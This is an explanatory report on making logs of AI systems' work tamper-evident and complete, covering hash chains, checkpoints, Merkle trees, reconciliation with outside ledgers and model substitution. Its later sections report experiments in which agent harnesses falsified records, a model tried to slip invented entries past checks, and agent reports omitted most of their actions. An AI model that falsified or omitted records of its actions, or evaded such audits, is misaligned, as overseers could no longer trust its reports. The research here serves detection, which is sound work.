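Chaining log records takes little computing time. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a small Python library that links records of AI-assisted work in a hash chain. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list, and checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event, and the check detected every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that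 the program works as intended. They did not test what happens if an owner recomputes all the later hashes, which Nakrani says would defeat the check.

### Removing the newest entries

If the employee deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety screen for AI agents that design genetic sequences, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. Shaw's database crash caused this kind of loss by accident.

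*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a system that filters what an AI assistant can see during screen sharing and keeps a hash-chained list of its decisions. Negi and Beshane acknowledge that the check on that list accepts a shortened chain, and even an empty one. If the bank relied on the same check, it could delete its entire log and still pass.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the last event. The 90% detection rate overstates the protection the chain gives, because an intruder who wants to hide what they have just done will target the end of the log.

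The remedy is for another party to keep a checkpoint, which consists of the newest hash and the number of entries. If the bank sends that party a checkpoint every evening, and one evening's checkpoint shows 10,000 new entries and a newest hash of e852, the bank cannot later present 9,990 of those entries as the full log for that day.

### Rewriting the whole chain

SHA-256 uses no secret, so the bank can edit an old entry and recompute the hashes from that entry onward. A year's log with one entry per application has 3.65 million entries and would take about 82 seconds to rebuild at the speed Nakrani measured. The bank's own signatures don't prevent this, because the bank holds the key and can sign the new version. An auditor can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the log with a hash kept elsewhere, as *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents' actions, also states.

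The supervisor can keep these checkpoints, or the bank can send a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the log. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates and timestamps its checkpoints this way. The planned version of the system uses "qualified" timestamps from approved providers, which the EU's eIDAS regulation presumes accurate unless someone shows otherwise.

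A timestamp shows that a log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. The bank could get two versions of Monday's log timestamped on Monday evening and decide a year later which one to hand over. A supervisor who expects exactly one checkpoint a day would notice a second one.

Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten. Daily checkpoints leave up to 10,000 applications open to change, and hourly ones about 400. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, suggests a checkpoint for every event in the highest-stakes work, such as assigning patients to groups in a clinical trial, and one per batch for routine work. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator can delay a checkpoint on purpose, so the supervisor has to follow up late ones.

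### When an intruder takes over the server

The bank can make forgery harder for outsiders by using a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a hash computed with a secret key. An intruder who can only write to the log's storage then can't produce valid entries. But someone who takes over the logging server also gets the key. Schneier and Kelsey solved this problem in the 1990s by replacing the key after every entry:

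1. The logging server and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key *A*₀.
2. For entry *j*, the server computes the chain hash *Y*ⱼ and adds MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ) to the entry.
3. The server computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and overwrites *A*ⱼ.
4. When the trusted machine receives the log, it recomputes all the keys from *A*₀ and checks the entries.

An intruder who arrives just after entry 5,000 finds only key 5,001. Recovering key 3,000 would mean running the hash function backwards, so the intruder can't forge entry 3,000. They can delete the last 100 entries but can't write replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap. A finished log also ends with a closing entry, and the intruder can't forge one at an earlier point.

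This property is called forward security. It doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, because from then on the intruder controls what the server records. It also doesn't stop a dishonest bank from changing its own log, because the bank could keep a copy of *A*₀ from the start and derive every later key. The supervisor therefore still needs checkpoints to detect changes by the bank.

Many operating-system loggers queue new entries and process them a little later, so an intruder who quickly gains administrator rights can change the entries while they wait. Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, addresses this much shorter gap by computing the MAC inside the kernel as soon as an event occurs. It combines the MACs into a running tag for the log and replaces the key each time.

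The Nitro paper also describes an attack on an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stored all its old tags unencrypted. An intruder could delete the latest entries and present an older tag as the current one. Nitro stores tags only occasionally and encrypts them. It performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better on realistic workloads. It lost almost no entries, while the other systems lost 31% to 98% under the same conditions. For an auditor, the lower loss probably matters more than the speed, since no integrity check can recover a lost entry.

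### Two versions for two auditors

Suppose the bank keeps two chains and shows the financial supervisor the one without the 300 unreviewed refusals, and the data protection authority the complete one. Each authority receives checkpoints that match its own version, so both logs pass verification. This is called a split view. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, hash chains alone detected none of ten such forks, but comparing each fork with a published checkpoint of the original exposed all ten.

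Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", which means that nobody can find two different logs with the same final hash. Despite its name, the property doesn't protect against this example, because the bank gives each authority a different final hash.

The two authorities can expose the bank by comparing checkpoints from the same evening. If one has Monday's checkpoint and the other has Thursday's, the hashes will differ even when the bank is honest. With a chain, the authorities would have to go through every entry between the two checkpoints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, which makes this comparison much shorter.

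### Merkle trees and short proofs

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. For the four entries above, the bank first hashes each entry separately, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then computes

*g* = H(*a* ‖ *b*), *h* = H(*c* ‖ *d*) and *k* = H(*g* ‖ *h*).

The last value, *k*, is the root, which the bank sends to the supervisor as the checkpoint. In practice, the bank puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

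An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. For entry 2, the bank supplies the entry together with *a* and *h*. The auditor computes *b* from the entry, *g* from *a* and *b*, and the root from *g* and *h*, and compares the result with *k*. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, about 105 days of applications, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB.

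The bank could send each applicant such a proof with the decision. But the proof includes the hash of the neighbouring entry, so the bank should hash every entry with a random value, as in a commitment.

A consistency proof shows that an old log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the supervisor holds *k*, and the log has since grown to seven entries. The new root is H(*k* ‖ *l*), where *l* covers entries 5 to 7. The bank supplies *l*, and the supervisor computes the new root and compares it with the current checkpoint. If the bank has changed entry 2, the left half of the tree no longer hashes to *k*, and the bank can't find an *l* that makes the computed root match the checkpoint. Other log sizes need more hashes, but *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a maximum of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 for a log of *n* entries. For the log with about a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or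 672 bytes. The two authorities can therefore ask the bank for a proof that connects Monday's checkpoint to Thursday's, which the bank can't produce if the checkpoints come from different versions of the log.

Crosby and Wallach also use the tree for lawful deletion. When the retention period for a group of entries ends, the bank removes them but keeps their combined hash, so the root stays the same. If the tree also records attributes such as expiry dates, the bank can prove that it deleted nothing too early.

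RFC 9162 specifies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log's operator can get around the document's checks by showing different versions of the log to different clients, so someone has to compare the versions. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) describes witnesses, which check that entries have only been added to a log since they last checked it and then countersign its checkpoint. An auditor can refuse any checkpoint without enough countersignatures.

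The witnesses also have to be independent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in a program that verifies software signatures. Users could require confirmation from several logs, but the program didn't check that the confirmations came from different logs, so one compromised log could supply them all.

For the bank, the two authorities could act as witnesses for each other. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and checks the log. If nobody examines a log, nobody will detect a change to it, however good the hashes are.

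### What the protection costs

Kao's system gives every event a record of the same size. It hashes a fixed number of fields, typically 8 to 12, and signs the result. The equal sizes hide details that a record's length can otherwise reveal, such as whether a patient's record includes a scan. But the auditor needs the original event to verify the hashes, so the operator still has to store the content somewhere. The method adds no random values to prevent someone from guessing the hashed content. It also lacks forward security, which Kao leaves to later work, so a thief with the signing key could forge records of past events.

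The measurements come from different computers and programs, so they show only the rough size of the cost:

| System | Protection | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Hash chain | 22.4 microseconds |
| Kao | Hashed fields and a signature | 28.4 microseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree and signed checkpoints | 47.6 microseconds |

Even the slowest would take the bank about half a second a day for 10,000 events. Beshane built and signed a Merkle tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checking one inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds. All of this takes far less time than waiting for the disk to confirm each entry.

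### When a blockchain adds something

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which no single party can easily rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish only the 32-byte checkpoint there and keep the log itself elsewhere. They estimate that publishing one checkpoint per 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The bank would pay about 23 cents a day on the cheaper network.

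They consider a public blockchain justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on who will hold the checkpoints. Otherwise, a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes a blockchain for agents' records, accepts that these alternatives may offer similar protection to anyone who trusts their operators. Neither proposal gives a bank much reason to use a blockchain for its supervisor, because the supervisor can store the checkpoints itself, at 32 bytes a day.

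A blockchain would help more if the bank and a foreign vendor disagreed about what the payslip agent did, and neither accepted the other's authorities. It would also help people who suspect the supervisor of losing or replacing checkpoints to protect the bank. They would still need to know which account publishes the bank's checkpoints. Otherwise, the bank could publish a second series from another account. If the bank loses the log, the blockchain shows only that a log once existed.

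### When the check fails

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the log. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of public certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal. Four logs signed checkpoints that were inconsistent with earlier ones, which is also what tampering would produce. But most of the 23 failures came from design mistakes or poor operation. Ayer attributes two to cosmic rays, and only one had a security breach as its root cause.

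The Yeti 2022 log failed because a single bit flipped in the hash of one entry. The notice *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* explains that repairing it would have required finding data that produce the wrong hash, which is infeasible. Chrome retired the log, although there was no evidence that its operator had done anything wrong.

If the bank's March log fails a check, the auditor should ask for the backups before accusing anyone. A backup that matches the supervisor's checkpoint contains the original log, and comparing it with the failed copy shows what changed. If the only difference is one unreadable character in a timestamp, the cause is probably a hardware fault, but a hardware fault is unlikely to have added a review to each of 300 refusals.

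### The claim a verified log supports

Suppose the March log has 310,000 entries and matches the checkpoint that the supervisor received at midnight on 31 March. The auditor can then state that these entries, in this order, are the ones the bank had committed to by that time. The match doesn't show that the entries are true or that none are missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that an event the bank never logged leaves every hash and checkpoint valid.

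The date in the claim is the date of the checkpoint. If the bank sent only one checkpoint for March, on the 31st, it could have rewritten the refusal of 14 March at any time until then. With daily checkpoints, it could have rewritten the refusal only until midnight on the 14th.

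## Whether anything was left out of a log

Suppose the bank scored 310,000 applications in March but logged only 306,900. The log matches the supervisor's checkpoint and nobody has altered an entry, but 3,100 applications (1%) are missing. The hashes cover only the entries the bank wrote, so an auditor needs to compare the log with another source to find the missing applications.

### Completeness and occurrence

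Financial auditors have long distinguished false entries from missing ones. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, defines occurrence as recorded transactions having really taken place, and completeness as the accounts including every transaction they should. The international standard ISA 315, as summarised by the accountancy body ACCA, also lists accuracy, which means that the amounts and other data in the entries are right. A log entry is faithful only if it meets both the occurrence and accuracy tests.

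| Property | What the auditor asks | A failure in the loan log |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Did anyone change an entry after writing it? | Someone edits a score from 515 to 485 |
| Occurrence | Did the recorded event happen? | The log has a review that nobody carried out |
| Completeness | Does every relevant event have an entry? | An applicant has a refusal letter, but the log has no refusal |

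An auditor tests occurrence by starting with a log entry and looking for the event, but has to start outside the log to test completeness. A tutor at OpenTuition (2017), a site for accountancy students, explains this with a payroll. An auditor who traces the wages paid back to the hours worked will never find unpaid hours, because they are not in the list of wages.

### Which list to sample from

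Suppose an outside printing firm mails the bank's refusal letters and keeps its own list of their application numbers. The firm is then a second writer, a party outside the bank's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In March it mailed 93,000 letters, and 1% of them have no entry in the bank's log. The auditor picks *n* letters at random from the firm's list and looks each one up in the log. If a share *p* is missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is

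*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, the chance of finding at least one omitted case is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the auditor draws the 300 cases from the bank's own log instead, the chance is zero. Even checking all 306,900 entries would not reveal an omission, because the log contains only the cases the bank recorded.

If the auditor finds all 300 letters in the log, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of refusals are missing. That still allows for up to 930 unlogged refusals. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 letters.

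Missing entries may also be concentrated in one place. Suppose the only letters without entries are the 300 refusals that went out without review on one busy Friday. They make up 0.32% of the month's letters, so a random sample of 300 has only about a 62% chance of including any of them. If the auditor instead draws the whole sample from that Friday's 3,000 letters, a tenth of which have no entry, the auditor is practically certain to find a gap. But the PCAOB does not let auditors project results from such a targeted selection onto the whole population.

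A computer can match application numbers, so the auditor does not need to sample them. The PCAOB gives effective automation as one reason to test every item. Sampling is still useful when a person has to look up each record, as with paper files in branches.

### Why the bank's own records cannot confirm compliance

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns the problem of omissions into a proof about what an auditor can conclude. It requires a claim to specify four things before anyone examines the evidence:

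- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Under version 2 of the review rule, an employee reviewed every refusal letter mailed in March before it went out" meets the requirements on policy and scope, and the bank can add the records and the decision rule. The claim "Our lending is careful" meets none of these requirements.

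The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that an action broke the policy. It is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

The proof rests on these premises:

1. The audited party writes its own records and may sign them.
2. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
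3. An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't control the writer or change its records.
4. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

The paper calls one possible history of the period, including its records, a "world". A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

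Suppose that in world *w*₁ the bank sends refusals A and B, both after a review. In world *w*₂ it also sends refusal C without a review and leaves C out of the log. The log contains A and B in both worlds. If *R*(*w*) stands for the records that a rule reads in world *w*, then

*R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂),

so the rule has to return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

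By the same reasoning, no sound rule that uses only the bank's records can confirm that every refusal complied if the bank could have committed another violation without changing any independent record. Signatures and checkpoints do not change this, because the bank signs A and B in *w*₂ exactly as it does in *w*₁.

Refuting a claim about every refusal takes much less evidence than supporting it, because one exception is enough. If letter C is on the printing firm's list but not on a complete, independent list of reviews, the bank broke its rule, even if other records are missing. The list of reviews has to be complete because otherwise an employee might have reviewed C and the entry might have been lost.

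The proof is simple, and auditors were testing completeness against outside sources long before it. It is mainly useful for showing which remedies cannot work. For example, a bank cannot resolve doubts about missing entries by using stronger signatures, because *R*(*w*₁) and *R*(*w*₂) remain equal.

The proof also sets a stricter standard than auditors normally use, since a sound rule is never wrong and auditors accept some risk of error. Auditors often find that a company's only records are in its own computer systems. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, Australian guidance on responding to audit risks, requires them to test the company's controls in that situation. It adds that, for revenue, such tests may be the best response to the risk of missing items. At the bank, an auditor could fill the log's disk to check that the system stops releasing scores, then find out who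 can switch the wrapper off. Good results would make omissions less likely, but would not justify the verdict "supported" in the strict sense.

### An email claim in five states of evidence

*Auditable Claims* applies its method to an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The paper narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email had to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant had to name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person had to approve it beforehand.

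Three records bear on this claim: the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The paper considers five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and allow email to any domain | The claim is undecidable, because settings do not record emails |
| B | Three records of one email that agree on recipient and attachment, with a valid grant | This email complied, but every other delivery still needs a match |
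| C | A delivered email with a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and a complete grant log with no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | An email for which the agent's log names no grant, while the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration | This email is undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and has three emails, and a gateway log that has four | The fourth email is undecidable |

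In state C, the only evidence of approval is a confirmation recorded by the agent's own interface. That confirmation is not a grant, and it does not show what the person understood when they clicked. In state D, the grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Only State E has a possible omission. The gateway's log contains an email that is missing from the agent's log, and no grant covers it. The claim covers only the agent's emails, and the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent this one because other people can use the same account. To explain the gap, the auditor needs another field, such as one recording which program connected to the gateway.

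### How realistic the premises are

The premise that the audited party never invents an entry is the least realistic. A bank that failed to review 300 refusals could log 300 reviews that never happened. Dropping the premise does not make the bank's log any more conclusive, because it only adds possible worlds, and a rule that could not be sound for the original set can't be sound for a larger one. Without the premise, refutations that rely on the audited party's own entries are slightly weaker, although few companies would invent evidence against themselves.

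The accuracy of the second writer, here the printing firm, matters more. If the firm loses its list for one day, the auditor can't find refusals missing from the bank's log for that day. If the firm enters a wrong application number, a refusal that the bank logged properly looks like an omission. The auditor therefore has to test the firm's list as well, for example by comparing its total with the number of letters on the postage bill.

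Whether a system counts as independent depends on who is under audit. *Auditable Claims* treats a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable when the firm checks its own agent developers, but not when a supervisor audits the whole firm, because both teams then belong to the audited party.

The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. If a company hands over electronic data that it received from someone else, the auditor must test either whether the company modified the data or the company's controls over the data. The supervisor should therefore get the list straight from the printing firm. Even then, the bank is the firm's customer and could ask it to leave entries out.

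The second writer also has to be at a point that every relevant action passes through. An employee who tells a customer at the counter that applying is pointless sends no letter, so neither the bank nor the printing firm has a record of the conversation. Finally, the premise about approvals fails if colleagues share a password.

### Agents whose harness writes the only record

The program that runs an AI agent is usually the only one that logs what the agent does. In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the program only adds entries, and one of these included a checksum that the program computed itself. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to cite a file and line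 for each. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework whose record an outsider could check in this way.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the agent harness aider and made aider write false records while it worked. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

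The same study also found real omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used agent harness, which was run exactly as released. In 28 runs the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained several calls, which SWE-agent does not accept. It rejected each of these replies, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Another 14 calls contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the remaining two omissions are unexplained.

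Since SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, the gaps mostly concern what the model attempted rather than what it did. An auditor needs a record of those attempts to tell whether an agent kept trying to get around a restriction. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

An agent's closing report is a poor substitute for a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most of the omissions come from summarising. But a regulator who receives only the report can't tell which actions the agent left out.

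### What careful readers miss

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a reader can notice that a record is false. They took 115 records of coding tasks and made one change to a copy of each, removing, altering or inventing a single item. They refined the changes until a language model that saw both versions side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Other sessions then judged single records:

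| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but largely because it flagged everything as suspect. All three models were much better at understanding the tasks, correctly naming the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. They also overrated their evidence: the share of citations they rated as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that rested on anything besides the agent's own words.

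The models reading the records had particular trouble with omissions. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Newer models may spot more alterations that leave some trace. But if an omission leaves a record identical to an honest one, no reader can tell the two apart from the record alone.

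### Reconciling a record with an outside ledger

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events in both directions. Dai and colleagues ran the agent harnesses in a closed environment that kept a second record, a ledger of all traffic between the harness and the model, every program started, and every file changed. A program then looked for items that were only in the ledger, which the harness had omitted, and items that were only in the harness's record, which it had invented or altered.

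In a test on 115 altered records, the program found 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, 38 of 43 invented items and all 28 rewritten items. The records came from runs that had not been used to write the comparison rules.

The number of false alarms depended on the exemptions. An agent harness legitimately adds some text of its own, such as an error message, and the rules have to exempt it. In this test, the researchers wrote some exemptions only after reading the records:

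| Unaltered records | Exemptions applied | Wrongly flagged as containing inventions or rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | Only the three kinds named beforehand | 37 |
| 115 | Later additions too, except an amendment for aider | 4 |
| 115 | All of them | 1 |
| 84 from new runs | All fixed before the first run | 0 |

Most of the 37 false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the agent harness never sends back to the model. Exempting that output was sensible, but the resulting count of one false alarm is too favourable because the researchers fitted the exemptions to these same records.

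The 84 new runs used another vendor's model and avoided this problem. The rules found 64 of 66 alterations, missing one omission and one rewrite. The omission check also correctly flagged 15 unaltered records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from all of them. To check that the lack of false alarms was not due to lax rules, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records from the two tests with ledgers from different runs. The rules flagged all 199.

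Zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 records a day, a 3.5% rate would mean 350 false alarms daily.

Dai and colleagues later added two more record formats under the same rules and found 52 of 56 alterations. They wrongly flagged no inventions or rewrites in 56 unaltered records. For one format, the script they had chosen beforehand found only three of eight omissions, but it found all eight after they decoded the format's database properly.

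In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules made 100 attempts to get an invented item past the checks. The original rules caught 65 of them. The rules were repaired after the first 50 attempts, and the repaired rules caught all of the next 50. In one format, however, they also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records, while the original rules had flagged none.

A ledger needs records from more than one source. In another experiment, an agent harness reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own log, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false result. The ledger also held the test program's result code, which exposed all 11 false reports and caused no false alarms in 14 runs with accurate reports.

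Whoever runs the closed environment could still rewrite the ledger, so the researchers asked the model's provider for its stored copies of the 708 model calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two formats added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, and these also matched. A provider's copies can therefore be used to check a ledger, but only for the calls the provider stores.

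The experiments covered only five agent harnesses, 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and one operator. The ledger can't confirm text that never reaches one of its recording points. It delayed each model call by about a millisecond and took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though a more compact version would take up only 1.08 times as much. The method should be easier to apply to the loan scorer, which has a fixed set of fields and makes one decision per application.

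### When two honest records disagree

Reconciliation already works on a large scale in EU derivatives markets, where both parties to a contract report it, so each party's report can be checked against the other's. According to Mondaq, trade repositories, the companies that collect the reports, have had to compare a set of fields since April 2024 and further fields since April 2026.

A-Team Insight reported that in data from early 2021, about 47% of open derivatives, some 20 million, had no matching report from the other party. A missing match does not prove that a firm hid a contract, since around 7% of daily reports arrived late and others broke the rules on format and content. In May 2026 ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, reported measurable improvements in the quality of these data.

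The bank and the printing firm would have the same difficulties on a smaller scale. If the bank logs a refusal late on 31 March, the firm may not mail it until 2 April, so it would be missing from the firm's March list. A shared application number and an agreed allowance for delays would resolve most of these mismatches without an investigation.

As with the row counts in the training data, matching totals are not enough, so they have to compare individual entries.

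### Sequence numbers

The sequence numbers that help a monitor handle late events can also reveal omitted ones, and they take fewer resources than a second record. The bank's website can give each application the next number before it is scored. A number may be missing from the log only because the applicant closed the page, so the bank should log abandoned applications too.

The wrapper needs to number each event before it writes the log entry. If it assigns the number only when it writes the entry, an omitted event never gets a number and leaves no gap in the sequence. Whoever writes the log should not control the program that assigns the numbers, because they could then renumber the entries.

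Even a good counter doesn't reveal every missing entry. A score from the branch spreadsheet never gets a number, so its absence leaves no gap in the sequence. Losing the newest entries also leaves no gap, as with a hash chain, so the auditor needs the counter's last value from another source.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used recorded agent sessions to simulate gaps in logs, then estimated the true number of actions using only the numbers on surviving records. The estimated range included the true number 94% of the time when records disappeared one at a time, but never when they disappeared in blocks of 12, and 0.2% of the time when 5% of actions bypassed the counter.

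### Estimating what every log missed

If there is no reliable counter, the overlap between two incomplete logs can give an estimate of how many events both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If log *A* has |*A*| events, log *B* has |*B*|, and |*A* ∩ *B*| are in both, the estimated total is

*N* = |*A*| · |*B*| / |*A* ∩ *B*|.

Suppose the bank's gateway logged 9,800 scores on one day, and a credit bureau recorded 9,500 enquiries for the same day's applications, 9,310 of which match scores in the gateway's log. The bureau's record therefore contains 95% of the applications the gateway logged. If it also contains 95% of all applications scored that day, the total is 9,500/0.95 = 10,000. The two logs together contain 9,990 different applications, so ten would be missing from both.

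The estimate assumes that the two logs fail independently. If one power cut stops both, they lose the same events, their remaining entries overlap more than those of independent logs would, and the estimate is too low.

Theodoro tested this on a system where the programs that forward two kinds of log stopped and restarted together. On average, 6.8% of actions appeared in none of the records. The range estimated from the two logs alone included the true total in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the agent's files and outgoing messages, raised this to 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly because the laptop had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If those runs count as failures, the success rate with the added record is just under the 90% target.

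Theodoro lists six conditions for using the method:

- no trustworthy counter is available;
- exact identifiers link the entries in different logs;
- at least two logs list the individual actions on every route, and no log loses a whole batch at once;
- one record is of a different kind from the others;
- events that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as other events;
- the margin of error allows for losses in blocks.

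An auditor has to check these conditions in the system's design, because an inaccurate estimate can look about as precise as an accurate one. In one simulation, Theodoro increased losses by a fifth for actions that the third record could not show. The share of ranges that included the true total fell to 19%, but the ranges barely widened. A bank that deliberately deletes awkward refusals could easily cause this error. The method therefore suits accidental losses better than concealment, and it estimates how many events are missing without identifying them.

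### Planted test cases

A supervisor can also create events itself and keep its own record to compare with the log. For example, its staff could submit 300 invented applications in March through the website, the branches and the call centre, keep a private list of the details, and ask the bank for the matching entries in April. By the same sampling formula, if the bank randomly fails to log 1% of applications, 300 test cases have a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission.

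This works only if the bank can't recognise the test cases. If the testers all name the same employer or apply on the same afternoon, a dishonest bank could make sure to log them. The test cases also have to resemble the cases the bank might want to omit. If the bank removes entries only after customers complain, some of the testers have to complain. If branch staff use the spreadsheet only for borderline applicants, they will never use it for a tester with a high income.

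The bank can plant cases itself by sending a known application through the system every hour. If the application is missing from the log, the bank learns within an hour that the wrapper has stopped working. This test detects faults, but it is no evidence against concealment, because the bank knows which case is the test and could log it while omitting others.

Test cases can also distort the bank's approval rates and applicants' credit records. The bank should mark them as tests once the supervisor has finished, and exclude them from its statistics. It should keep their log entries, because deleting them would create the kind of gap the test was meant to find.

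### What Article 12 leaves unsettled

According to *Auditable Claims*, Article 12 of the AI Act requires the recording of events but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. A bank that claims to review every refusal can therefore comply with Article 12 and still have no evidence beyond its own word that its log is complete.

In the article's defence, a law that covers so many kinds of system can't name a printing firm as the second writer, and supervisors can look for evidence elsewhere. The objection is right about what the logs can prove, but that is no reason not to require them. The printing firm's list has no scores, model versions or reviews, so without the bank's log an auditor could establish that a letter went out but not why.

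*Auditable Claims* proposes that guidance ask each operator to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to reconcile the two records routinely. The paper did not test its method, and its review of current guidance did not cover the two draft standards on logging. A second record also gives another organisation personal data, so the paper would limit that record to the fields the decision rule requires. Checking whether the bank logged every refusal requires the printing firm to keep the application number and the mailing date, but not the applicant's income or score.

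## Whether a recorded output came from the recorded system

Even if the bank's log matches every checkpoint and has an entry for every letter on the printing firm's list, an entry can name the wrong model. An entry recording that model version *v* turned input *x* into output *y* under settings *s* is faithful if *y* = *f*ᵥ(*x*, *s*) and that run produced the output the bank used. The second condition matters because two models can give the same output. If the recorded model would score an applicant at 430, but the bank used a cheaper model that gave the same score, the entry would meet the first condition and still name the wrong model.

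### A vendor that logs one model and runs another

Suppose the vendor of the payslip agent's language model serves a quantized copy of the certified version, with its weights rounded from 16 bits to 4. This cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter, and many answers stay the same. The vendor still returns the certified version's name, which the bank logs. The log has an unaltered entry for every request, so no check on the log itself exposes the swap.

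Reading the answers is also a poor way to check which model produced them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judging a model from its output unreliable, even when the answers are good. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of vendors serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's. It also cites a fault at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely words and went undetected for weeks. Both cases show that a served model can drift far from the advertised one before anyone notices, though neither shows deliberate substitution.

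### Why a rerun gives different numbers

The obvious check is to rerun some log entries on a trusted copy of the model. This is easy for the loan scorer because the auditor can replay 300 applications and compare the scores. It is harder for a language model, which may produce different text each time, even with identical settings.

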